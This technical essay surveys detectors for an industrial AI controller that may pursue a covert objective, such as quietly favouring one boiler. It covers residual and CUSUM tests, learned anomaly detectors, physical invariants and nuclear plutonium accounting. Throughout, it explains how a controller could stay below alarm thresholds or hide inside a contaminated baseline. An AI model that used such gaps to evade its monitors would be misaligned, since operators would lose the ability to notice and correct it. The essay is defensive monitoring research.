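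Broader scores also include the manipulated variables, but they are of limited use here. *Multivariate Controller Performance Analysis* (Shah, Patwardhan and Huang, 2002) describes a benchmark for cases where variation in both the inputs and the outputs matters. The benchmark requires a model of the process. It would penalise a controller that moved the fuel valves too much, but not one that held a steady 60/40 split, which involves no extra movement.

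Another of their benchmarks compares a model predictive controller's actual performance with the performance expected from its design, measured by the controller's own cost function. If that function includes fuel and nothing improper, a 60/40 split should show up as a slightly worse score, subject to the same noise as the fuel chart. If someone left a penalty on boiler B in the cost function, the controller scores best by putting less load on boiler B. Shah and colleagues consider the general problem of assessing model predictive controllers unsolved, because these controllers behave nonlinearly when they reach limits and the usual benchmarks assume linear control. Policies learned by reinforcement learning are usually nonlinear too, and some run without an explicit cost function that could be used to score them.

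## Detectors that predict the plant and watch for errors

A chart of the two fuel flows would quickly show that the boilers' load split had changed, but a fouled burner on boiler B would justify the change. To find out whether a fouled burner is the reason, an engineer needs to know whether boiler B still makes the right amount of steam from its fuel. A detector built on a model of the plant can check this. It predicts the next sensor readings from recent measurements and the controller's commands, then subtracts the predictions from the actual readings. It raises an alarm when the differences, called residuals, grow too large.

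These detectors handle feedback better than ordinary charts do. When a controller opens a cooling valve, the model predicts more cooling, so the correction does not register as an error. For the same reason, the detectors can miss a covert objective. The model takes every command as an input, whatever the reason for it, so the residual tests only whether the plant responds to commands as predicted. A controller can pursue a covert objective without changing that response.

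### From model to alarm

Engineers can write the model from physical equations, fit it to plant records, or train a neural network on those records. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add hybrids that combine a neural network with known physics. The standard mathematical version is the state-space form:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

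y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the plant's state at sample k, a list of internal quantities that sensors may not measure directly. The commands are u and the measurements are y. A describes how the state changes on its own, B how commands change it, and C how the measurements depend on it. D describes the immediate effect of commands on measurements, and is zero for most plants. Random disturbances are represented by w, and sensor noise by v.

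Since the detector cannot read x, it keeps an estimate, x̂, and corrects it at every sample. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, give the usual scheme:

r(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k) − D·u(k)

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + L·r(k)

Here r is the residual, and L sets how strongly r corrects the estimate. A Kalman filter calculates L from the known sizes of the disturbances and the sensor noise. The detector then combines the residuals into one number, J = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is the covariance of the residuals when the plant is healthy, and raises an alarm when J exceeds a threshold. This is the T² formula from the control charts, applied to prediction errors instead of raw readings.

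For boiler B, suppose that steam output takes a few minutes to follow the fuel. Near 50 tonnes an hour (t/h), each extra tonne of fuel supports about 12.5 extra tonnes of steam. With one sample a minute, a simple model is

x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) + 2.5·u(k)

where x is the steam output minus 50 and u the fuel flow minus 3.75. When the controller moves to a 60/40 split, it cuts boiler B's fuel to 2.96 t/h, so u is −0.79. Leaving out the correction term, the model predicts that output will be 1.98 t/h lower after one minute, 3.56 t/h lower after two and 9.88 t/h lower in the end. The real boiler settles 10 t/h lower. That leaves a residual of about −0.1, which comes from using a straight line for a slightly curved fuel formula.

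If a fouled burner reduced boiler B's steam output by 5%, the steam meter would settle at 38 t/h instead of 40, and the residual would be about −2 t/h. So if the split has changed and the residual is near zero, the engineer can largely rule out the burner and start investigating the controller. The residual couldn't have led the engineer to suspect the controller, because it is nearly as small at 60/40 as at 50/50.

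### Judging one sample or many

A stateless test checks each residual separately and raises an alarm when its size passes a threshold. A stateful test accumulates evidence over time, usually with a CUSUM of the residual's size, where the slack subtracted at each step is slightly above the average residual size of a healthy plant.

The two tests differ in how much error can build up without an alarm. Over 100 samples, residuals can add up to 300 units without triggering a stateless test with a threshold of 3 units. Over the same samples, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 10 limits the total to 10 + 100 × 0.5 = 60 units.

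In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues surveyed earlier detectors and found that the vast majority used stateless tests. They then tried stateless and stateful tests on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized water-treatment plant built for security research. In one trial, a pump kept dosing acid after the controller had told it to stop, while reporting that it was off, and only the stateful test raised an alarm.

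### The harm that stays below the alarm

Urbina and colleagues' detector caught every attack in these first trials, but they doubted that this meant much. A detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers choose. Every detector has a rate of zero against an attacker who knows the threshold and stays under it, so the rate can't show which detector is better.

They proposed measuring harm instead. An engineer picks a variable that matters, such as the level in a tank, and works out how far something could push it per unit of time without raising an alarm. Repeating this for different alarm thresholds gives a curve of the greatest undetected harm against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less harm for the same frequency of false alarms. The time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate, because a rate of 0.1% could mean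 one false alarm a day or one a year, depending on how often the detector makes a decision.

This is the most useful measure in the security literature for anyone worried about covert objectives, because it doesn't require examples of the covert behaviour. It also applies to controllers that nobody has tampered with. If the reward function penalises alarms, training can push a controller to operate just below the alarm threshold, as an informed opponent would.

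Urbina and colleagues applied the measure in three settings. In the SWaT plant, they studied a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above its high-level mark. Under the stateless test, undetected manipulation could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so tight that false alarms became frequent. A CUSUM test prevented the overflow with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The researchers call this rate tolerable, though it means eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate is based on only eight hours of normal operation.

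The quality of the model also mattered. In the stage that controls acidity, a pH below 5 damages the filtration membranes. Undetected manipulation took more than five minutes to push the pH that low when the detector used the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes when it used either of the other two.

The second setting was a working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The researchers couldn't attack it, so they recorded its network traffic and calculated how far false readings could have deviated without being detected. The CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test. Predicting a signal using another that closely tracked it also worked better than predicting each signal from its own past.

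The third setting was a simulation of frequency control on a power grid. An autoregressive model predicts a measurement only from its own recent values, while a state-space model also uses the commands. Using the state-space model instead of the autoregressive one cut the largest undetected frequency deviation roughly tenfold.

That last result may not carry over to an AI controller with a covert objective. In the simulation, something altered the controller's proper command on its way to the equipment, so the effect no longer matched the command. A model that takes the command as an input is well suited to detecting such a mismatch, but a covert objective doesn't create one, since the boiler controller commands 60/40 and the boilers run at 60/40.

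A model that ignores this distinction may even do better here. The PCA chart in the boiler example signalled the new split because it had learned the controller's usual split, which the physics of the boilers did not require. Operators looking for covert objectives would therefore want both kinds of detector. One learns the joint pattern of commands and readings and can show that the controller's behaviour has changed. The other predicts how the plant will respond to the commands and can show whether the equipment explains the change.

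### Putting a figure on the boilers

The harm measure requires somebody to decide what counts as harm. For the boilers, extra fuel is the natural choice. The fuel lost before an alarm is the extra fuel per hour multiplied by the average delay of the two charts of total fuel, each set to one false alarm a year.

| Split | Extra fuel (t/h) | Lost before a Shewhart alarm (t) | Lost before a CUSUM alarm (t) |
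|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.005 | 34 | 7.8 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 62 | 2.7 |
| 70/30 | 0.080 | 17 | 1.8 |

The most blatant of the three splits burns the least extra fuel under either chart because it is detected soonest. Under the CUSUM, the subtlest split burns the most, but 7.8 tonnes is about an hour's fuel for the factory, and the owner might reasonably accept that. The table leaves out the extra wear on boiler A, which may cost more than the fuel. An auditor who doesn't know the controller's objective can't be sure of measuring the right harm.

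When the danger is physical, engineers can estimate the risk while the plant runs. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simulated chemical reactor whose level sensor gives false readings. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the false readings begin, and the residual triggers no alarm before the level crosses its safety limit. The paper's system continually estimates whether the plant could reach an unsafe state without an alarm, and how near that state is. It warns operators when the risk is high, but doesn't try to detect the false readings themselves. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, the warnings came well before potential damage.

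Azzam and colleagues treat such a warning as weak evidence, comparable to a failed login. It shows that hidden manipulation could do damage in the plant's current state, not that any is happening. The warning would help against the compromised optimiser Koelemij describes, but would do little about a 60/40 split because that split is never unsafe.

### Learned detectors on three testbeds

Many recent detectors use neural networks that learn from records of normal operation how sensor readings and actuator states change together. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines four of these and a fifth detector, GeCo, which derives a process model automatically from the same kind of records. It uses recordings from three testbeds: SWaT, the water-distribution testbed WADI, and HAI, which simulates part of its process. This gives fifteen pairs of detector and dataset.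 The recordings contain staged attacks, so they test detection of interference rather than of a controller's hidden goal.

Shi and colleagues used a formula like the one for T² to score each residual by its distance from a baseline of normal residuals. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random moment during an attack scores higher than a random normal moment. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

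They also set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On the normal part of SWaT's test recording, the four neural detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of samples, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The study doesn't identify what had changed in the plant, but the four neural detectors' baselines clearly no longer described normal operation. Three of them still ranked attacks fairly well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85, but an operator would have seen only an alarm that was on about four-fifths of the time during normal operation.

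One remedy is to update the baseline. Shi and colleagues did this every hour by refitting it to a 12-hour window of recent data, and paused the updates when alarms became frequent. Across the fifteen pairs, the mean AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 when every pair was updated. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only the seven pairs whose scores had stayed high. Updating lowered the AUC for each of the other eight pairs.

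The selective policy is hard to apply in practice because the screening statistic is calculated from the entire recording, and operators would have to decide whether to update before the recording was complete. The policy also transferred poorly to a batch distillation plant, the system in the study most like a chemical works. The screen recommended an update for 17 recordings from that plant, and results improved on five and got worse on eight.

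Each cell gives the share of SWaT attack samples that operators would have seen flagged under that approach, then the share of normal samples flagged (false alarms).

| Detector | Original baseline and threshold | Original baseline, threshold from recent data | Baseline and threshold from recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
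| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

GeCo did best with its original settings and lost nearly all its detections after updating. One reason updates can do this is that SWaT's recording includes an attack that lasted about ten hours, most of the 12-hour window. As the window moved forward, the attack became part of the baseline. The pause was meant to prevent this, and it did for FuSAGNet, whose AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.709 with plain hourly updates but rose to 0.920 with the pause. The pause made no difference for TranAD or GeCo.

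A covert objective would last much longer than ten hours. Suppose the boiler controller moved to 60/40 on a Monday morning. With a 12-hour window that ends an hour before the present, the baseline would contain only 60/40 operation by that night. The pause would not delay this much, since refitting resumes after at most 24 hours. The CUSUM of total fuel needs 5.6 days on average to signal that split. If the plant refreshed the CUSUM's baseline on the same schedule, the new split would become part of the baseline before the chart had accumulated enough evidence to signal.

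A more accurate model doesn't reliably improve detection either. Shi and colleagues modified one detector, GDN, which reduced its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27.3%. Its average precision, another measure of how well scores separate attacks from normal operation, started at 0.573 and either fell to 0.452 or rose to 0.593, depending on whether they also refitted the baseline.

### When the baseline contains the behaviour

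Even a fixed baseline depends on the quality of the data used to build it. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training eleven detectors on SWaT data to which they had added attack samples labelled as normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attack samples that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1.

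The best detector on clean data, a neural network that reconstructs short sequences of readings, scored 0.881. With 1% contamination from randomly chosen attack samples, it scored about 0.44. Three methods that compare each new sample with its nearest neighbours in the training data also lost more than half their scores at that level, probably because a few bad samples are enough to give later bad samples a close match.

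PCA and three other simple methods did much better, with scores that never fell by more than 0.068. They summarise the whole training set, so a few odd samples change them little. PCA had a lower score with clean data, 0.813, but the trade-off looks worthwhile for a plant that isn't sure of its records. Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds using clean, correctly labelled data, so a plant with bad records throughout would probably do worse.

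No method solves the problem if the AI was already controlling the plant when engineers recorded the baseline, because 100% of the data is then contaminated rather than 1%. A detector trained on a year of 60/40 operation would even sound the alarm if someone corrected the controller. This is likely at any plant that installs its monitoring after its AI, or retrains the detector after each new version of the controller.

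Records from manual operation are the natural alternative. Yokkaichi should have plenty from before the AI was installed. Records from the six months when operators reviewed the AI's recommendations wouldn't work, because the settings they typed in were often the ones the AI had recommended.

A detector trained on manual operation, though, would also flag intended improvements. The AI at Yokkaichi uses about 40% less steam than the operators did, so such a detector would signal from the first hour and keep signalling, mostly because of improvements the company paid for. It couldn't distinguish these from the effects of a hidden preference.

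Manual records are more useful for fitting a model of the equipment, such as how much steam boiler B makes from a given fuel flow, because that relation doesn't depend on who sets the fuel. But the records cover only the conditions operators chose, and a model fitted between 45 and 55 t/h may predict badly at 30. An AI that operates outside the recorded conditions will cause residuals for that reason alone.

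Old records also go out of date as equipment wears and engineers modify it, and the only way to get new ones that the AI had no part in is to switch it off for a while. If manual control at Yokkaichi still used as much steam as before, a week of it each year would add about 1.3% to the plant's annual steam use. The plant would also need operators who could still run the column by hand. These are modest requirements, but the staffing would be harder at a plant that bought its AI because experienced operators were hard to find.

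The simulator used to train the AI can also serve as a baseline with little extra work, but only if the simulator isn't the source of the problem. If the controller avoids running boiler B hard because the simulated boiler wrongly tripped at high load, a detector built from the same simulator would share that error, and the controller would never run boiler B hard enough to reveal it.

### Two histories with one record

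Some changes would escape even a perfect model with a clean baseline. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define them precisely. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the measurements at time t from a plant that starts in state x₀ and experiences an outside interference u. The interference is undetectable if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

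y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) for all t ≥ 0

The left side describes a plant with interference, and the right side describes a plant without it. If both plants produce identical records for all time, no monitor that uses only those records can tell them apart, regardless of its computing power.

The boilers are a harmless example of the same principle. If the plant records only header pressure and total fuel, a 60/40 split and a 40/60 split look identical, with the pressure on target and fuel use at 7.52 t/h. No analysis of that record could show which boiler the controller was sparing, but a fuel meter on either boiler would.

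Pasqualetti and colleagues also design a filter for a linear plant with a known starting state and no noise, and prove that its residual departs from zero whenever detectable interference occurs. Under these conditions, a single monitor catches all interference detectable from the record, and catching more would require a different record. Real plants don't meet these conditions. If the starting state is unknown, the filter needs time to settle and can miss interference that fades quickly. Noise also makes interference that matches its statistics undetectable.

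The definition covers interference from outside the known system. A controller's commands are ordinary inputs to the plant, so a covert objective that works only through them doesn't count as interference. The plant's record is also the same for two controllers with different goals if they have issued the same commands so far. For example, a controller might spare boiler B only when demand exceeds 110 t/h. Until demand gets that high, no monitor of the plant could distinguish it from a controller that never spares that boiler.

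### Predicting the controller

Engineers can also reverse the method and predict the commands from the measurements. A residual then means that the controller has departed from its expected rule. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) include this as a separate check in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, a longer report on the same research. In this check, a second copy of the control algorithm calculates what the command should have been. They conclude that engineers can detect bad commands from an untrusted controller if they can trust the plant's sensors and actuators.

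Monitors usually connect to the supervisory network, which carries data between controllers and the control room. A compromised controller can report one command on that network and send a different one to the valve. A monitor on the wiring between the controller and its field devices reads the command the valve actually receives.

The report calls the second controller straightforward to implement, which is true for a PID controller because its whole rule fits on one line. Xue and colleagues do much the same for a linear controller, with a detector at the plant that predicts each command from the measurements. Both schemes require someone to know the correct rule already, and for an AI controller the only complete statement of that rule is the trained policy.

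*SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers the rule from the controller's recorded inputs and outputs. The method searches for a compact formula that reproduces the commands, allowing for controllers that switch between several modes, and then flags commands that don't fit the formula. The researchers worked without the control code because state-owned operators they dealt with classify it as confidential, and some vendors withhold it even from the plants that run it. A buyer of a proprietary AI controller could easily lack access to its code too.

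This method is attractive for detecting covert objectives because it produces a readable formula. If the recovered rule for the boilers gave boiler B a smaller share of every load, an engineer could see that and ask why. None of the other detectors here produces anything so direct. But the method assumes trustworthy sensor readings, and Zhou and colleagues exclude logic too complicated for a succinct equation. Such an equation might usefully approximate a policy that sets two valves from one column's readings, but probably not a large neural network that moves thirty valves. A small preference could also be hidden by the approximation error.

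The recovered formula also has the baseline problem when used as a detector, because it describes whatever the controller was doing when the engineers collected the data. A simpler check that suits AI controllers well has the same problem. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the approved policy, feed it the same readings as the live controller and compare their commands. This would reveal an intruder's changes or an unannounced new version, but if the approved policy already spared boiler B, the commands would match and the check would miss it.

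## Mass and energy balances and other physical invariants

An invariant is a relation that physics or the plant's design requires to hold. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. Because this is true no matter who runs the plant, engineers can check it without a baseline of past operation, although they need some experience with the meters to decide how much error to allow. A detector trained on the plant's records does depend on such a baseline, and it treats whatever the records contain as normal, including any preference the controller already had.

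Invariants are good at revealing false readings, leaks and theft. They are less useful against a covert objective, because when a controller favours one boiler over another, the boilers still burn real fuel and make real steam, so the mass and energy balances hold.

### Checking a water tank

Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, start from the level in a tank:

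x(k+1) = x(k) + α·[u_in(k) − u_out(k)]

Here x(k) is the level at sample k, u_in and u_out are the flows in and out, and α, which depends on the tank's dimensions, converts a flow into a change in level. A program predicts the level from the two flow meters and compares it with the level sensor. It averages the size of the differences over several readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a tolerance that engineers set by experiment.

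Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, an inflow of 2.4 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.8. Its level should rise by 5 mm a minute. If someone freezes the level reading, the gap between prediction and reading grows by 5 mm a minute and averages 27.5 mm over ten one-minute readings. An alarm with a tolerance of 20 mm would catch this. One with a tolerance of 50 mm would take longer, and one with a tolerance of 2 mm would probably sound whenever the water sloshed.

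Adepu and Mathur call the tank rule state-agnostic because it holds whatever the plant is doing. Other invariants are state-dependent, which means they apply only in a particular operating state. For example, when the inlet valve is open, the inlet flow meter must show some flow. Some state-dependent rules come from the plant's design rather than from physics. One of Adepu and Mathur's rules requires a feed pump to be off whenever the pressure across the filters is above a limit, even though the pump could physically run then.

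Design rules are the more promising kind for finding a covert objective. The two boilers' combined steam output must match what the factory draws, apart from small changes in header pressure. This holds at any split between the boilers, so checking it would not reveal a split that wastes fuel. But an engineer can also write rules based on what the stated objective implies. Fuel use is lowest when an extra tonne of steam takes the same amount of fuel from either boiler. At a 60/40 split, it takes 0.082 tonnes of fuel from boiler A and 0.078 from boiler B, which would immediately violate a rule requiring the two figures to match. The engineer needs accurate fuel curves to write this rule, and a fouled burner would change them. For a controller that moves thirty valves under many constraints, working out the best operation could be as hard as designing the controller.

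### Two hackfests on a water plant

Adepu and Mathur wrote invariants for SWaT, the testbed on which Shi and colleagues compared learned detectors. They put the invariants inside the plant's controllers, which checked them on every control cycle. Outside teams from industry and universities then attacked the plant at events in 2016 and 2017, after receiving technical details of it a month in advance. For the second event, the researchers added another copy of the checks that read its data from the historian, the database where a plant stores its records.

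| Trial | Attacks | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own attacks, before the events | 37 | 33 | 4 |
| 2016, checks in the controllers | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 2017, checks in the controllers | 31 | 21 | 10 |
| 2017, checks at the historian | 31 | 24 | 7 |

The detection rate fell from 89% on the researchers' own attacks to 56% and 68% when other people chose the attacks. This supports Urbina and colleagues' warning that detection rates depend on which attacks are chosen.

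Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 didn't disturb the process while it was under observation. One, for instance, blanked an operator's screen. The invariants didn't cover the other two. One team opened a valve that the plant uses only when washing its filters, and the researchers had written no invariants for that stage. Another team ran a backup dosing pump alongside the main one, and no invariant covered the water's chemistry.

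In 2017 both copies missed all four attacks on the remote input/output units, which carry sensor readings to the controllers. Teams disconnected the units for a few seconds, and both the controllers and the invariants went on using the last values received. Three other attacks altered records in the historian, and only the copy that read from the historian caught them.

Invariants make falsifying readings laborious. An attacker who ran a pump while reporting it as off would also have to falsify the levels of the tanks on either side and the flow meter between them, and then readings further downstream. The checks produced no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 event, although a valve that sometimes opened slowly did set them off. Adepu and Mathur count those alarms as correct because the process was abnormal, but the checks can't distinguish a worn valve from an attack.

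None of these 49 attacks resembles a controller that reports truthfully and pursues a preference of its own. The nearest case is probably an intruder who overrode the dosing commands in 2016. The checks caught this because the new setpoints differed from the ones the researchers had written into them, so detection depended on a record of the designers' intentions. Such a record is slow to write, since Adepu and Mathur did it by hand for 42 sensors and actuators, and a commercial plant may have hundreds or more.

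### When the meters disagree

Real balances never close exactly, because every meter is slightly wrong. Data reconciliation is the standard way to deal with this. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes all the balances hold, allowing larger corrections to less accurate meters. In symbols, it chooses corrected values x̂ that minimise

Σ (x̂ᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ²

subject to the balances, where yᵢ is the reading of meter i and σᵢ its usual error.

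Suppose the steam meters on boilers A and B read 60.5 and 40.1 t/h, each with a standard error of 0.5, and the header meter reads 99.1 with a standard error of 1.0. The boilers appear to make 1.5 t/h more than the header receives. Reconciliation divides the mismatch among the meters in proportion to their variances. It subtracts 0.25 from each boiler reading and adds 1.0 to the header reading, giving 60.25 + 39.85 = 100.10.

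A gross-error test checks whether the mismatch is too large to be ordinary scatter. Here the three errors combine to a standard error of √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1.0), or 1.22 t/h, so a mismatch of 1.5 t/h is an unremarkable 1.2 standard errors. If the header meter had read 97.1 t/h, the mismatch would have been 3.5 t/h, or 2.9 standard errors. A test that allows 5% false alarms would flag that mismatch, because its threshold is 1.96 standard errors.

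To identify a faulty meter, engineers need each meter to appear in more than one balance. If they also compare each boiler's steam output with its fuel use, a bad steam meter on boiler A will cause a mismatch in both the header balance and boiler A's fuel balance, but not in boiler B's. Engineers usually leave out each meter in turn and check which omission makes the mismatch disappear.

An engineer investigating the 60/40 split can use reconciliation to establish that the split is real and not the product of a faulty meter. But the software spreads a bad meter's error over the good meters too, so an operator who sees only the corrected values may never learn that the raw readings disagreed. A plant should record and chart the corrections, because a meter that needs the same correction every day has a steady error.

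### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on a problem much like detecting a covert objective. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or weapons. The plant can run normally and deliver its product while someone removes a little plutonium. That person may be the operator, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't simply trust the operator's figures.

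Their main tool is a mass balance. Over an accounting period, the material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

In nuclear material accounting, the difference between the recorded and measured inventories would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the deadline as one month after an abrupt diversion, or one year after a gradual one begins. The agency's advisers recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detection with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

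These percentages determine how large a loss has to be. Let σ be the standard deviation of MUF when nothing is missing. If errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645σ will sound falsely 5% of the time. A true loss moves the centre of the curve upwards. To put 95% of the curve above the alarm level, the centre must lie another 1.645σ beyond it, so the loss must be at least

1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

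In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this to Rokkasho, a planned Japanese plant that would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1% of throughput, the accepted international figure. Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the smallest loss detectable at this standard was 246 kg a year, more than 30 times the goal.

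Miller's figures imply a standard deviation of about 75 kg. A loss of 8 kg spread over the year is only about a tenth of that, so it raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman reviewed the argument fifteen years later and found that the IAEA's expected uncertainty was still 1%. The agency had adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could achieve, then stopped using the term for it. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and co-wrote the 2014 paper, so these assessments are not independent. But specialists who design monitoring for such plants agree on the main point. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* (Frey, Bakel and colleagues, 2011) describes the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at Rokkasho as low even with the most optimistic accounting methods then in use.

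Rokkasho has still not reached full operation. Its owner expects to be extracting 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by the 2030 financial year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). At 1% uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss would be about 105 kg, or 13 times the goal.

### Shortfalls with innocent explanations

When a balance doesn't close, the cause is usually hard to establish. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that Tokai, an older plant, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Lyman recounts that a few months later officials attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which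 left 59 kg unexplained. He doubts that anyone could know these quantities so precisely.

At a fuel factory on the same site, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the equipment. The material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and inspectors couldn't rule out that at least 8 kg of it had gone elsewhere. They wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and recover the powder, but it refused at first. The eventual clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million and brought the MUF below 10 kg.

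Measurement practice can also create a shortfall. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant whose staff filtered samples before analysing them. The analysis therefore missed undissolved fuel particles, and the inspectors thought the plutonium in them was adding to the discrepancies.

These explanations could account for a missing kilogram without theft, just as the fouled burner could account for the 60/40 split. Kuperman and colleagues argue that inspectors will often be wrong if they announce a possible theft before they are certain, but will miss the deadline if they wait. Frequent false alarms have also led operators to ignore detection systems or switch them off.

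### Shorter balances, process monitoring and cameras

Miller suggested fixing this by closing the plant's balance every week, so that each balance covers much less material. A week's share of his annual throughput is about 144 kg, and 1% of that is 1.4 kg. A loss of 4.7 kg in a week, well below the 8 kg goal, would then meet the detection standard if we ignore errors in measuring the inventory.

A full physical inventory takes about a week, so nobody can do one every week. Near-real-time accounting instead estimates the material inside the running equipment. The IAEA introduced it at four large Japanese plutonium facilities because, according to *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), standard accounting couldn't give high confidence of timely detection there.

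Materials accounting detects sudden losses much better than gradual ones. *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) calculated the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss in a large American plant at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Balance period | Fuel chopping and dissolving | Chemical separation | Plutonium storage |
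|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 64% | 97% | 26% |
| 30 days | 25% | 82% | 24% |
| 180 days | 11% | 25% | 17% |
| 360 days | 9% | 20% | 13% |

These are design calculations, and they assume that inspectors either have instruments as good as the operator's or can verify the operator's measurements. Losses from storage are hard to detect because it holds up to 9.9 tonnes of plutonium, so even a small percentage error in measurement amounts to several kilograms. A plant that keeps less material in its tanks is easier to audit. With storage for only 1 tonne, the chance of detecting the loss within a week would rise from 26% to 99%.

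Hakkila and colleagues also considered operators who falsify their data. Their plant has several balance areas in a row, so an operator who overstates what leaves one area also overstates what enters the next, where the material then appears to be missing. When inspectors had to test for falsification as well as loss, the 97% figure for the separation area fell only to 94%.

A covert objective would resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top row, because a controller with a steady preference has no reason to concentrate its effects in one week.

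Process monitoring looks for the actions needed to cause a loss of material. Frey and colleagues considered an operator who deliberately leaves some fuel undissolved, so that 8 kg of plutonium leaves with the discarded cladding over 90 working days. A mass balance would probably miss this loss. But their chemical model showed that the operator would have to make fairly large changes to temperature, acid concentration or reaction time, which ordinary instruments would easily detect. They add that guaranteeing that the instrument data are genuine is still an open problem.

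The same is true of the boilers, where a chart of the difference between the two fuel flows signals a 60/40 split long before a chart of total fuel does. But Frey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, as did Bin Shams and colleagues with their simulated faults. An auditor of an AI controller would have to work backwards from each plausible purpose.

Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, modelled a plant with more than a hundred measurements and applied Page's test, a form of CUSUM, to its material balances. They connected the resulting alarms to the plant's security systems and administrative checks, and concluded that combining this evidence could greatly improve detection of both sudden and gradual losses.

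Inspectors also use containment and surveillance, mainly seals on tanks and cameras at transfer points, which don't depend on measuring plutonium accurately. Kuperman and colleagues consider these a useful complement to better accounting but no substitute for it, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to cover. Seals and cameras are also of little use against an AI controller, which acts through the plant's own valves and doesn't need to carry anything past a camera.

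### The leak at THORP

In 2005 a mass balance at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England revealed a large loss that every other safeguard had missed. A pipe that fed dissolved fuel into a measuring tank had cracked, possibly as early as July 2004, and broke more seriously around 15 January 2005. About 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid collected on the floor of a sealed cell. Nobody was hurt and nothing escaped from the cell.

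The operator's board of inquiry traced the leak through the shipper-receiver difference, which compares the nuclear material that arrives in the spent fuel with the amount the plant measures. THORP calculated this difference for each campaign, or batch of fuel, and it was normally within ±0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, recounts the sequence of events from the board's report.

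| Date | Accountancy figures | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Campaign A: 0.59% | No concern |
| 17 March 2005 | Campaign B: 3% | An independent check confirms the figure; staff suspect a calculation error and work continues |
| 22 March | Early figures for campaign C show no significant loss; a recheck of A still looks unusual | Safeguards staff speed up the final calculations |
| 13–14 April | Final figures: 3.9% for A, 9% for C | Managers request a camera inspection on 15 April |
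| 18 April | About 19 tonnes of uranium missing | The plant shuts down on 19 April; the camera finds the liquid on 20 April |

The final figure for A was more than 8 times the normal allowance, and the final figure for C was about 20 times the allowance. Even so, more than a month passed between the first clear signal and the shutdown.

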